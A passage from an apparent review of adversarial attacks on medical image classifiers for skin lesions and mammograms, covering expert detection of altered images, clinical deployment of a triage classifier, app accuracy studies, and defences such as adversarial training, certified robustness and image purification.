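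The classifier had correctly identified 44 cancers, but it called 42 of them normal after the generator removed the cancerous tissue. It had also correctly classified 319 normal images, and it called 209 of them cancerous after the generator inserted such tissue. Altogether, the alterations reversed 69.1% of its correct answers. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker could train such generators on mammograms from elsewhere, since these are widely available. Dermoscopic images are also widely available, although the study did not test them.

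### Whether experts notice

Zhou and colleagues also asked five breast-imaging radiologists to pick out the altered mammograms. The radiologists first judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences displayed alongside, before judging a new set of 440.

| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before training | Real images accepted, before training | Altered images spotted, after training | Real images accepted, after training |
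|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The share of altered images a reader spots means little without the share of real images they accept. After training, the reader with 13 years' experience spotted 65% of the altered images but also rejected about half of the real ones. Much of that reader's apparent improvement therefore came from being more suspicious of images in general. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly benefited, spotting more altered images while still accepting nearly all the real ones. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting altered images.

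Even the best reader, a radiologist, would be of limited use for detecting altered images. Before training, the radiologist spotted 71% of the altered images and wrongly rejected 6% of the real ones. If one image in 1,000 were altered, the radiologist would flag about 85 images for every altered one caught. The readers also knew to look for fakes, which a doctor in a busy clinic would not be doing.

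The experiment has two limitations as evidence about skin images. The team shrank the mammograms to roughly half their original width and height, which may have hidden traces of the alteration. The readers also judged only whether an image was real, not whether it showed cancer. Whether an image shows cancer is the more important question for PGD, because a melanoma with an invisible perturbation still looks like a melanoma. Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may easily catch such an attack when the software's answer contradicts what they see. That protection is weaker for early melanomas that resemble nevi, and there is none if no expert examines the image.

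Unlike radiologists, dermatologists can compare the picture with the patient's skin. Removing a melanoma from a photograph will not deceive a doctor who examines the mole, so the risk is greatest where a photograph is used instead of an examination.

### A missed melanoma and a needless operation

If a classifier labels a melanoma benign, the patient may wait months before seeking help again, and the cancer can grow and spread in that time. Freeman and colleagues give a five-year survival of 91–95% for melanomas found early, and attribute up to 75% of skin-cancer deaths to melanoma. How much a missed diagnosis lowers a patient's chance of survival depends on how fast the tumour grows and how soon someone examines it again.

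A false alarm leads to worry, an appointment and perhaps an operation that leaves a scar. These harms are smaller for each patient but can affect many more people. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (2022), Jahn, Navarini and colleagues tested the app SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions at a Basel hospital. The app flagged 224 as high-risk, while dermatologists found nine suspicious. A dermatologist and two other imaging systems all classified 193 of those 224 as benign. The team kept the app's results from the patients because so many were false alarms.

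The extra alarms did not catch more melanomas. Pathologists confirmed six melanomas among the 61 lesions they examined, and the app and the dermatologists each flagged five of the six. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* describes a much larger Dutch trial with a similar outcome. Nearly 20,000 members of a health insurance plan took part, some with free access to an app and some without. After a year, those with the app were no more likely to have been diagnosed with skin cancer, but they had made more visits for benign lesions.

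A false alarm is also easier to correct than a missed cancer. It sends the patient to a doctor, who may see that the mole is harmless, and if the doctor does remove it, a pathologist finds that it is benign. A lesion that the classifier wrongly clears may not be examined again unless the patient returns.

### An attack on 10,000 lesions

In an invented example, a clinic uses a classifier to triage 10,000 lesions, of which 300 are melanomas and 9,700 are benign. Without an attack, the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. One attack makes it miss half of the melanomas, and a separate attack makes it wrongly flag half of the benign lesions. Neither attack changes its results for the other kind of lesion.

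| | No attack | Half the melanomas missed | Half the benign lesions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 285 | 150 | 285 |
| Melanomas missed | 15 | 150 | 15 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 1,940 | 1,940 | 4,850 |
| All lesions flagged | 2,225 | 2,090 | 5,135 |
| Overall accuracy | 80.5% | 79.1% | 51.4% |
| Cleared lesions that are benign | 99.8% | 98.1% | 99.7% |

The first attack raises the number of missed melanomas from 15 to 150 but reduces specialist referrals by only 6%. A clinic could easily mistake that drop for a change in the kind of patients it sees. The second attack adds 2,910 needless referrals, and staff would notice the crowded waiting room within days.

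The negative predictive value in the last row, the share of cleared lesions that really are benign, is a particularly poor warning of an attack. Like accuracy, it stays high when melanomas are rare, and clearing all 10,000 lesions would still give a value of 97%. A better warning would be the number of melanomas that pathologists confirm among the flagged lesions, which falls from 285 to 150. But that number would reveal an attack only after the pathology results came back, and none of these totals would reveal an attack on one person.

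### With and without a clinician

How much of this harm reaches patients depends on whether a clinician reviews the software's answer. In the Basel study, dermatologists assessed lesions before and after seeing the scores from two imaging systems. The systems had flagged 47 and 39 lesions, but the scores led the dermatologists to recommend removing only three more, all of them benign. So these doctors mostly disregarded false alarms. The study is less informative about false reassurance, because the dermatologists had formed an opinion before seeing the scores. A doctor who sees the software's answer first might be easier to mislead.

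In parts of England, the National Health Service (NHS) already discharges patients based on a classifier's result, without a dermatologist's review. The classifier is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics. After a doctor refers a patient with suspected skin cancer, DERM analyses images of the lesion. The NHS can discharge the patient if DERM classifies the lesion as benign, while a higher-risk result leads to a faster specialist appointment.

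In *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that DERM goes live in all 18 NHS trusts in South East England from autumn 2026, extending it to another 9 million people. Twenty-five English trusts already used it. Skin Analytics estimates that the region could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment, saving 13,500 consultant hours a year.

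NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while researchers gather more evidence on its clinical and cost-effectiveness. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. Daly, the company's founder, writes in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that DERM can be used without a doctor, except that a dermatologist should review the result for patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest.

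According to the company's own monitoring, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. Stanciuc also cites a 2024 white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, written for an NHS England programme, in which DERM was right 99.8% of the time when it ruled out melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists examining patients in person. These rule-out figures appear to be negative predictive values, which would make them less impressive than the 98% sensitivity. In the invented clinic, the classifier missed half of the melanomas and still had a negative predictive value of 98.1%.

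None of the experiments in the table tested DERM, so they don't show how well it resists attack. But because of its place in the care pathway, if ink, a lens sticker or an edited file led it to clear a melanoma, the person who took the photograph might be the only one with a chance to notice.

In June 2026, Skin Analytics announced DERM Zero, which takes the same technology outside the hospital (Skin Analytics, 2026). It assesses lesions from an ordinary smartphone photograph, without a dermatoscope or a second review. It has a Class III CE mark, the European Union's certification for the highest-risk medical devices. The company intends healthcare providers to offer it in places such as pharmacies and general practices, which could involve many more cameras, and more people with access to them, than a hospital photography service.

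### Ten apps with no attacker

Patients who use consumer apps have to interpret the result alone. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) mentions 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer. Elizabeth Zhang of Northwestern University and her colleagues tested ten publicly available apps and published the results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in December 2026. They used two ordinary photographs of each of 193 lesions, all from different patients and with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*, 110 lesions were benign and 83 were cancerous or precancerous, including 20 melanomas.

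HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026) summarises the results of a study that set two benchmarks, a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%.

| | Range across the ten apps | Apps that met the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancerous and precancerous lesions | 42.2–96.4% | 2 |
| Specificity, same task | 0–80.0% | 1 |
| Sensitivity, melanoma | 0–100% | 2 at 100% |

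No app met both benchmarks. The two that caught every melanoma had specificities of only 13.9% and 14.5%. At 13.9%, an app would send about 8,350 of the invented clinic's 9,700 people with benign lesions to a doctor. The number would probably be lower, because the study included only lesions that had looked worrying enough for a biopsy. Another app missed all 20 melanomas. With so few melanomas, its true sensitivity could be as high as about 17%, which would still be too low to be useful.

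The conditions probably favoured the apps, because trained clinic staff took the photographs and people at home are likely to take worse ones. Patients with darker skin were underrepresented, so the results are weaker evidence of how the apps perform for them. The researchers did not name the apps, so it is unclear whether any were among the three that Oda and Takemoto attacked with stickers. Of the 16 apps that first qualified for the study, six had disappeared by April 2026.

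In their 2020 review, Freeman and colleagues found nine studies, most of them small and poorly designed, of six named skin-lesion apps. In one study, the app could not evaluate 45% of the images. SkinVision, the best-studied app, had a sensitivity of 80% for cancerous and precancerous lesions and a specificity of 78%. Clinicians took the photographs in these studies, and in most they also chose the lesions, so the reviewers expected the apps to perform worse for ordinary users.

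### Ordinary error and deliberate attack

Whether attacks or ordinary errors cause more missed cancers depends on how good the classifier is and how many images an attacker can reach. Let Se be the classifier's normal sensitivity, Sa its sensitivity on attacked images, and s the share of cancer images that the attacker alters. Ordinary errors miss a share 1 − Se of the cancers, and the attack adds s × (Se − Sa). The two are equal when

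s = (1 − Se) / (Se − Sa)

| Normal sensitivity | Share the attacker must reach, if the attack hides every cancer | Share the attacker must reach, if it leaves sensitivity at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 25% | 67% |
| 42.2% | Impossible | Impossible |

For the weakest apps, ordinary errors are a larger problem than attacks. An app that already misses more than half of the cancers leaves fewer for an attack to hide, and the app that missed all 20 melanomas leaves hardly any. Developers of these apps would help patients more by improving ordinary accuracy than by defending against perturbations.

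The more accurate a classifier is, the fewer images an attack must alter to cause as many missed cancers as ordinary error does. If DERM's sensitivity really is 98%, an attack that hid every cancer it reached would need to reach only one cancer image in 50 to double the number missed. Patients altering their own skin are unlikely to reach that share, since few people with a suspicious mole want to hide a melanoma from their doctor. Malicious software that edits every file at a large hospital could exceed it locally. On the published evidence, ordinary error has done far more harm than attacks, but that evidence comes mainly from accuracy studies, which are not designed to detect attacks.

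A classifier's average sensitivity does not protect a patient whom an attacker has targeted. Ordinary errors tend to fall on lesions that are hard to classify, but an attacker can hide a melanoma that the classifier would otherwise have caught easily.

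## Training classifiers on attacked images

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a classifier's training images and trains it to classify them correctly. In one test on dermoscopic images, this made a network much harder to mislead with small pixel changes, but the network then missed more cancers in unaltered images.

### Minimising the worst loss

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

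min over θ of (1/m) Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ′, yᵢ), with every pixel value of xᵢ′ within ε of xᵢ

Here θ stands for the weights, m is the number of training images, xᵢ is an image, xᵢ′ is an altered version of it and yᵢ is the correct diagnosis. The attacker solves the inner maximum and the developer solves the outer minimum. Mądry and colleagues trained their attack-resistant network this way, using PGD to approximate the maximum.

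For a linear classifier, the worst-case attack can be computed exactly, which shows why training on attacked images can reduce accuracy on clean ones. Suppose that a pixel value is higher in melanomas than in nevi by an average of D. An attacker can lower it by ε in the melanomas and raise it by ε in the nevi, which leaves a difference of D − 2ε. If D is smaller than 2ε, the attack reverses the average difference, so relying on the pixel does more harm than good, and training pushes its weight towards zero. The classifier then loses any accuracy that the pixel added on clean images.

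Deep networks also use patterns that are informative but easy to reverse. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on five kinds of medical image, none dermoscopic. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a network gave a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis, then relabelled the image with that diagnosis. To a specialist, the new images would have looked like the originals with the wrong labels. A second network trained only on these images still reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on unaltered microscope images of tissue, compared with 11% for guessing. It must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack had changed.

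### One training step

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* benchmarked five networks using typical settings. The computer takes a batch of 32 images with their diagnoses. It holds the weights fixed and runs ten steps of PGD on each image, changing each pixel value by at most two grey levels in total. An attacked melanoma keeps the label "malignant". The computer then updates the weights on the attacked images, as in ordinary training. It has to attack the same images again in the next round because the old perturbations were computed for weights that have since changed.

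Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so running ten before each weight update takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. A one-step attack takes only about twice as much as ordinary training, but the network then trains on weaker examples.

The network learns to resist the changes used in training, but PGD with a budget of two grey levels never produces a rotated mole, a pen mark or a coloured dot on the lens. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a network may overfit to the type of attack used. According to Xu and colleagues, a network trained with a small budget (ε) lacks robustness, and one trained with a large budget lacks accuracy.

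They therefore drew a new ε at random for each batch, between 0.01 and 0.04, and attacked only about half of the batches. Before adversarial training, their melanoma network classified 87.5% of clean images correctly, but none after four steps of PGD. After standard adversarial training, it classified 80.2% correctly under the same attack, and with the random ε it classified 82.4% correctly. Another version, which gave extra weight to images that the network already misclassified, reached 82.8%.

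These results look almost too good, and Xu and colleagues do not report the defended network's sensitivity or its accuracy on clean images. If most of the test lesions were benign, a network could score this well under attack by calling nearly everything benign. Another of their results raises the same doubt. They applied 14 ordinary changes, such as blur and rotation, in small increments and measured how often the network's answer changed from one image to the next. The rate was 9.5% for the original network and 0.0% for the one trained with the varied budget, but a network that always gave the same answer would also score 0.0%.

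### How AutoAttack tests a defence

A defence can also look strong because it hampers the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a network is extremely confident, its loss gradient may shrink to almost nothing, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many early defences relied on such hidden gradients and failed against stronger attacks.

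Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to make such mistakes less likely. It sets its own step sizes, so a tester cannot weaken it by choosing poor ones, and it credits a network with an image only if every attack fails. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its step size as it goes.
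- Auto-PGD aimed at a chosen wrong answer, with a loss that compares differences between the network's scores and still works when the network is overconfident.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another diagnosis.
- Square Attack, which tries random square changes and needs only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that accuracy under attack was lower than originally claimed for all but one of them, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so an attack designed for a particular defence may reduce its accuracy further.

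### Five networks on dermoscopic images

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* used 3,297 images from the ISIC archive, 1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant, and kept 660 for testing. The researchers trained each network once normally and once adversarially, then attacked both versions with a perturbation budget of four grey levels, twice that used in training.

The table gives each result before and after adversarial training. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and F1 score. Accuracy gives the number of errors, and the number of cancers caught is F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1)). If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, about 300 of its images should show cancer.

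| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Cancers caught on clean images, of about 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% → 60.2% | 0% → 27.9% | 269 → 74 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.5% → 70.2% | 0.3% → 47.0% | 260 → 112 |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% → 70.2% | 0% → 0.2% | 245 → 109 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% → 46.5% | 0% → 7.4% | 265 → 250 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% → 82.3% | 12.7% → 73.8% | 279 → 262 |

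Only ConvNeXt was usable after training on attacked images. The other four networks were less accurate under attack than calling every lesion benign, which would be right about 55% of the time. ConvNeXt kept most of its accuracy on clean images, and the article calls the loss minor. But it missed 17 more cancers, which lowered its sensitivity from about 93% to 87%.

The other four rows show signs that something went wrong in training or testing. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 correctly classified 82.7% of images under the one-step attack but only 60.2% of clean ones. DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B2 were also more accurate under that attack than on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack should never exceed clean accuracy. On clean images, AUROC fell to 0.452 for ResNet-50 and 0.393 for EfficientNet-B2, both worse than chance.

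One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network using averages collected during training. Averages from attacked images may not suit clean ones. ConvNeXt is the only one of the five networks that does not use batch normalisation. If this was the cause, the ranking is weak evidence of which designs resist attack. The article suggests instead that the two networks built for phones, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, failed because they use depthwise convolutions, a kind of filter that needs little computation. ConvNeXt also uses depthwise convolutions, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

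The attack was also weaker than the full AutoAttack, because the team ran only two of its four components, Square Attack and the first version of Auto-PGD. The other version of Auto-PGD does not work on a two-class problem because its loss compares at least three diagnoses, but the fourth component, Fast Adaptive Boundary, would have worked. ConvNeXt's 73.8% might therefore be too high. The team trained each network only once, so another run could give a different ranking. The oddities in the study's results are a better reason for caution than the modest reputation in machine learning of the journal that published it, the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications*.

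### More careful tests on other medical images

Mouton and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they tuned each model extensively and presented their work at an established medical imaging conference. They used a version of adversarial training called TRADES, whose loss has two parts:

ℓ(y, f(x)) + β × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The training loss has two parts. The first measures the classification error on the clean image x. The second, weighted by β, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the perturbation δ moves the predicted probabilities. A larger β favours stable predictions over accuracy on clean images. Here β was 5, and the perturbation budget was four grey levels in both training and testing.

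Under AutoAttack, the ordinary models' accuracy was at most 0.04%, while the adversarially trained models kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, depending on the dataset. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 to 12 percentage points. ConvNeXt's figures on dermoscopic images fall within or close to these ranges, so they are more believable than the rest of that benchmark's results.

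Mouton and colleagues also found that adversarial training can make classifiers more accurate on images that are degraded but not attacked. On retinal scans damaged by blur, noise, compression and other changes, it raised balanced accuracy from 27.7% to 60.9%. It helped on four of the five datasets, but not on chest X-rays for pneumonia. A skin clinic with several kinds of camera might value this more than protection from attack. But the damage was artificial, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and earlier remedies for skin classifiers had helped less on natural images than on artificially altered ones.

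Larger perturbations are harder to defend against. *SORA* (2026) presents a method that needs less computation because it trains on one-step attacks. On microscope images of tissue, its network classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly, but only 35.5% when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to eight grey levels.

### Two weaker studies of skin images

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, compared three defences on a ResNet-50 trained with ISIC images. They report that adversarial training cut the attack success rate by 58%, lowered clean accuracy by 12% and made training take 1.8 times as long. An increase in time this small is more consistent with training on one-step attacks than on ten-step PGD.

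Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by the first, cut the attack success rate by 38% but worked less well against PGD. Combining adversarial training with image compression and filtering blocked 72% of attacked images. Gerhart and Iyangar write that this combination preserved 89% of the original clean accuracy, which they call a 3% drop. The two figures agree only if clean accuracy fell from 92% to 89%.

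The experiment they describe does not match these results well. They used Nightshade, a program that corrupts training images so that a model learns the wrong thing, but their figures for adversarial training are for attacks on a finished model. They do not report ε, so readers cannot compare the attack's strength with that in other studies. Their five classes did not include melanoma, and the only cancer was squamous cell carcinoma.

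*Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports an even better recovery on photographs of skin disease. After adversarial training, a vision transformer classified 90.0% of attacked images correctly. This defence needs to be tested with AutoAttack, because most of the 49 defences that Croce and Hein retested with it were less accurate than first reported.

### Why surviving one step proves little

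*CAMEO* repainted the skin around the lesion in copies of the training images to stop a classifier from relying on that skin. It did not train on attacked images, but used the fast gradient sign method to test whether the repainting also made the classifier harder to attack. The test set had 342 images, half of them melanomas.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
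|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, balanced data | 84.8% | 21.3% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 37.7% | 50.0% |
| CAMEO | 83.6% | 32.5% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 41.5% | 50.0% |
| CAMEO-Skewed | 79.5% | 40.9% | 27.2% | 28.9% | 38.6% | 50.3% |

At an ε of 0.01, the model that was most accurate on clean images correctly classified only 29 of the 342 attacked images. CAMEO-Skewed, which used repainted melanomas to make up for the shortage of melanomas in the training data, correctly classified 93, though its accuracy on clean images was about five percentage points lower.

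Accuracy then rises again as ε grows, even though it should not. An attacker with a budget of 0.10 can still use the change of 0.01, so the baseline's true accuracy at 0.10 is at most 8.5%. The one-step attack misses the smaller change because its step is too long. Each row ends at 50%, the score a model would get on this balanced set by giving the same answer every time.

The five-network benchmark shows that a one-step test can greatly overstate a model's robustness. Its ordinary ResNet-50 classified 65.0% of images correctly under the one-step fast gradient sign method, but only 0.9% under 20 steps of PGD and none under AutoAttack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* treats the one-step method as a minimum test that any robust model must pass, though a model that passes may still not be robust. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) gives a similar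 warning about its own results, which come from one-step attacks and short runs of PGD.

CAMEO's ε values apply after normalisation, which rescales the pixel values before they enter the network. With the usual normalisation for networks pretrained on ImageNet, an ε of 0.01 equals about 0.6 of a grey level. An ordinary image file cannot store a change that small, so an attacker would have to alter the image after the software had opened it. Even CAMEO-Skewed failed on nearly three quarters of the images at this strength.

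### Nine more missed melanomas

The invented clinic from the previous section sees 10,000 lesions, 300 of them melanomas, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 95%. If adversarial training lowered the sensitivity to 92%, the clinic would miss 24 melanomas instead of 15 when nobody attacks.

Whether the nine extra misses are worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Let d be the sensitivity lost on clean images, g the sensitivity gained on attacked ones, and s the share of melanoma images that an attacker alters. The gain and the loss are equal when

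s × g = (1 − s) × d, or s = d / (d + g)

| Sensitivity gained on attacked images | Break-even share, if training costs 3 points | Break-even share, if it costs 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 74 points | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 40 points | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| 20 points | 13.0% | 23.1% |

Even in the most favourable case, an attacker would have to alter the images of about 12 of the clinic's 300 melanomas before this defence prevented as many missed melanomas as it caused. ConvNeXt's loss was closer to the 6-point column. Nobody has documented such an attack in a clinic, so unless malicious software is perturbing every file, the defence would probably cause more missed melanomas than it prevented.

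The gain g would also be small against the pen marks, lens stickers and misleading words that fooled actual products.

The clinic could lower its threshold to get back to 95% sensitivity, but it would then flag 97 more benign lesions for each percentage point of specificity lost. A robust network might, however, make fewer mistakes on blurred or badly lit photographs. A developer could check this by testing both versions on photographs from the clinics that will use the classifier.

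### Guarantees from random noise

AutoAttack can only show that particular attacks failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved how large a change this answer must withstand:

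R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability that the network gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is the limit on the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly. Their new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one, so the probability of the leading answer cannot fall much. If σ is 0.25 and p is 75%, R is 0.17.

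Nobody can compute p exactly, so the software estimates it. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes the procedure. The software uses a small sample of noisy copies to find the most common answer, then a fresh, larger sample to calculate a cautious lower limit for p. If that limit is not above one half, the software gives no answer.

Certified diagnoses of skin lesions are hard to find in the literature. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) certified a related task, outlining the lesion, on 2,694 dermoscopic images in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*. Their software decides whether each pixel belongs to the lesion. Noise makes this harder, so they first cleaned each noisy copy of an image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. They scored the certified outlines by the Dice coefficient, which is 1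 for perfect overlap with the correct outline and 0 for none.

| Noise σ | Certified radius R | Dice, noise removed first | Dice, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

The outlines remain fairly good, but the guarantee covers only very small changes. Each 384 × 512 image had 589,824 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.67 allows each value to change by about a fifth of a grey level when the change is spread evenly over the image. Brightening the whole image by one grey level is a change of size 3.0, more than four times the radius. A PGD perturbation of four grey levels can reach a size of 12.

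Stronger noise would extend the radius but destroy more detail. Laousy and colleagues saw that noise removal could blur the edges of lesions, which could hide the irregular border of a melanoma. A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a classifier that called every lesion benign would have perfect certificates despite missing every cancer.

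## Cleaning or flagging altered images before diagnosis

A clinic can also process each image before classification. Unlike adversarial training, this does not require retraining the classifier. A purifier tries to remove any perturbation, and a detector tries to recognise attacked images so that staff can set them aside. Both have worked well on dermoscopic images, but in those tests the attacker took no account of the defence.

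### Adding noise to remove a perturbation

*Reversing Skin Cancer Adversarial Examples by Multiscale Diffusive and Denoising Aggregation Mechanism* (Wang, Li and Shen, 2022) presents a purifier for skin images. It starts from a common hypothesis that adversarial examples lie in a region where real photographs seldom fall. The defender does not know the perturbation's direction or size, so cannot subtract it. Random noise can break up the attacker's pattern whatever its direction, and a denoiser can then remove most of the noise.

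The software first makes copies of the image at a quarter, half and twice its original size, and keeps one at full size. In each round it does the following to every copy:

- It adds random Gaussian noise.
- It denoises the copy and limits the pixel values to the permitted range.
- It averages the copy with resized versions of the copies nearest to it in size.

After three or five rounds, the software returns all four copies to the original size, averages them and passes the result to the classifier.

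Wang, Li and Shen add the noise over several rounds because a simple denoiser cannot remove a large amount at once. The total noise has a variance of 0.125, so with five rounds the noise added in each has a standard deviation of √(0.125/5), or 0.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 40 grey levels, far more than the perturbation. But the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, so smoothing removes much of it.

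The denoiser looks for the image x′ that minimises

Σ [ |x′ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ| + |x′ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − x′ᵢ,ⱼ| + (γ/2)(x′ᵢ,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]

Here x is the noisy image, and i and j give a pixel's position. The first two terms, called the total variation, add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so they favour a smooth image. The last term keeps the result close to x, and γ sets the balance between smoothness and closeness to x. The method needs no training, and Wang, Li and Shen intended it to use little enough computation to run on phones.

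### Accuracy with and without the purifier

They tested the purifier on a ResNet-50 that sorted images from the 2019 ISIC challenge into eight diagnoses. The article's text gives 5,331 images, but its counts for the eight diagnoses add up to 25,331. They compared the purifier with three earlier defences: bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels; super-resolution, which redraws the image at a higher resolution; and the neural representation purifier (NRP), a network trained to remove perturbations. In the table, the first figure under each attack is for a perturbation budget of two grey levels and the second is for six. The multiscale purifier has two figures for clean images because the number of rounds differed.

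| Defence | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 1.0% / 12.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 53.8% | 6.5% / 10.3% | 9.0% / 0% | 9.5% / 3.0% |
| Super-resolution | 79.1% | 6.2% / 7.5% | 18.3% / 0.1% | 22.8% / 3.3% |
| NRP | 52.8% | 30.6% / 65.6% | 38.5% / 32.3% | 39.1% / 33.2% |
| Multiscale purifier | 69.1% / 65.7% | 56.8% / 46.1% | 62.3% / 53.0% | 64.3% / 53.6% |

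The multiscale purifier restored far more correct answers than the earlier defences in nearly every test. It also helped when the attacker computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and used them against MobileNetV2. In that setting, AutoAttack perturbations limited to six grey levels reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy to 31.2% without the purifier and 57.7% with it.

These accuracies are less impressive given that 50.8% of the images show nevi. A program that always answered "nevus" would be almost as accurate as the purified classifier was against PGD at six grey levels, and more accurate than it was against the one-step attack. Wang, Li and Shen report that their purifier matched or beat the others for each of the eight diagnoses, but that results for some, such as actinic keratosis, still had much room for improvement.

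The purifier lowered accuracy on clean images by 12.9 or 16.3 percentage points, which matters even when nobody attacks because the clinic has to run it on every image. By the break-even formula for adversarial training, with accuracy in place of sensitivity, an attacker would have to alter about 17% of all images, or about 24% with the larger budget, before purification prevented as many errors from PGD as it caused.

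### What smoothing does to a pigment network

The denoiser's formula shows which parts of a lesion are most at risk. Consider a dark line n pixels wide on an even background. If the denoiser lightens the line by an amount a, the total variation falls by 2a in each row that the line crosses, and the last term rises by nγa²/2. Ignoring small changes to the background, the sum is lowest when

a = 2 / (nγ)

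A line one pixel wide therefore loses ten times as much contrast as a band ten pixels wide, and disappears if its original contrast was below 2/γ. The classifier works on 224 × 224 pixel images, in which the lines of a pigment network may be only a pixel or two wide. Uneven thickness and spacing in those lines are signs of melanoma. Shrinking the image discards more fine detail, and two of the four copies averaged at the end have been shrunk.

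Wang, Li and Shen included several image sizes to preserve structure, but they did not measure how well the network, dots or streaks survived. The lower accuracy on clean images is the only sign of how much useful detail the purifier removes. Adding more noise improved protection but lowered clean accuracy. They settled on a minimum clean accuracy of 65%, which they consider comparable to that of doctors choosing among several skin diseases. A clinic whose classifier scored 82% without purification might not accept that minimum. *HQMSGAN*, an article on another defence, also notes that denoising and smoothing often remove vital details.

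The same formula suggests that the purifier would do little against physical attacks, because pen marks and the soft spots made by a lens sticker are broad and would keep most of their contrast.

### Purifiers that redraw the image

A diffusion model can replace the simple denoiser. *LightPure* (2024) describes the usual method, first used in the purifier DiffPure. The software adds enough noise to mask the perturbation but not the main content of the image. A network trained to turn noise into realistic images then removes the noise step by step. The network can fill in plausible detail where a smoothing filter would leave a blur.

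The detail in a cleaned image must be accurate as well as plausible to support a diagnosis. A cleaning model trained mostly on nevi might redraw an irregular pigment network as a regular one, making a melanoma look more benign. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes a similar trade-off for images in general, in which adding more noise removes the perturbation more reliably but makes the result less like the original. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) discusses an accuracy drop caused by diffusion purifiers.

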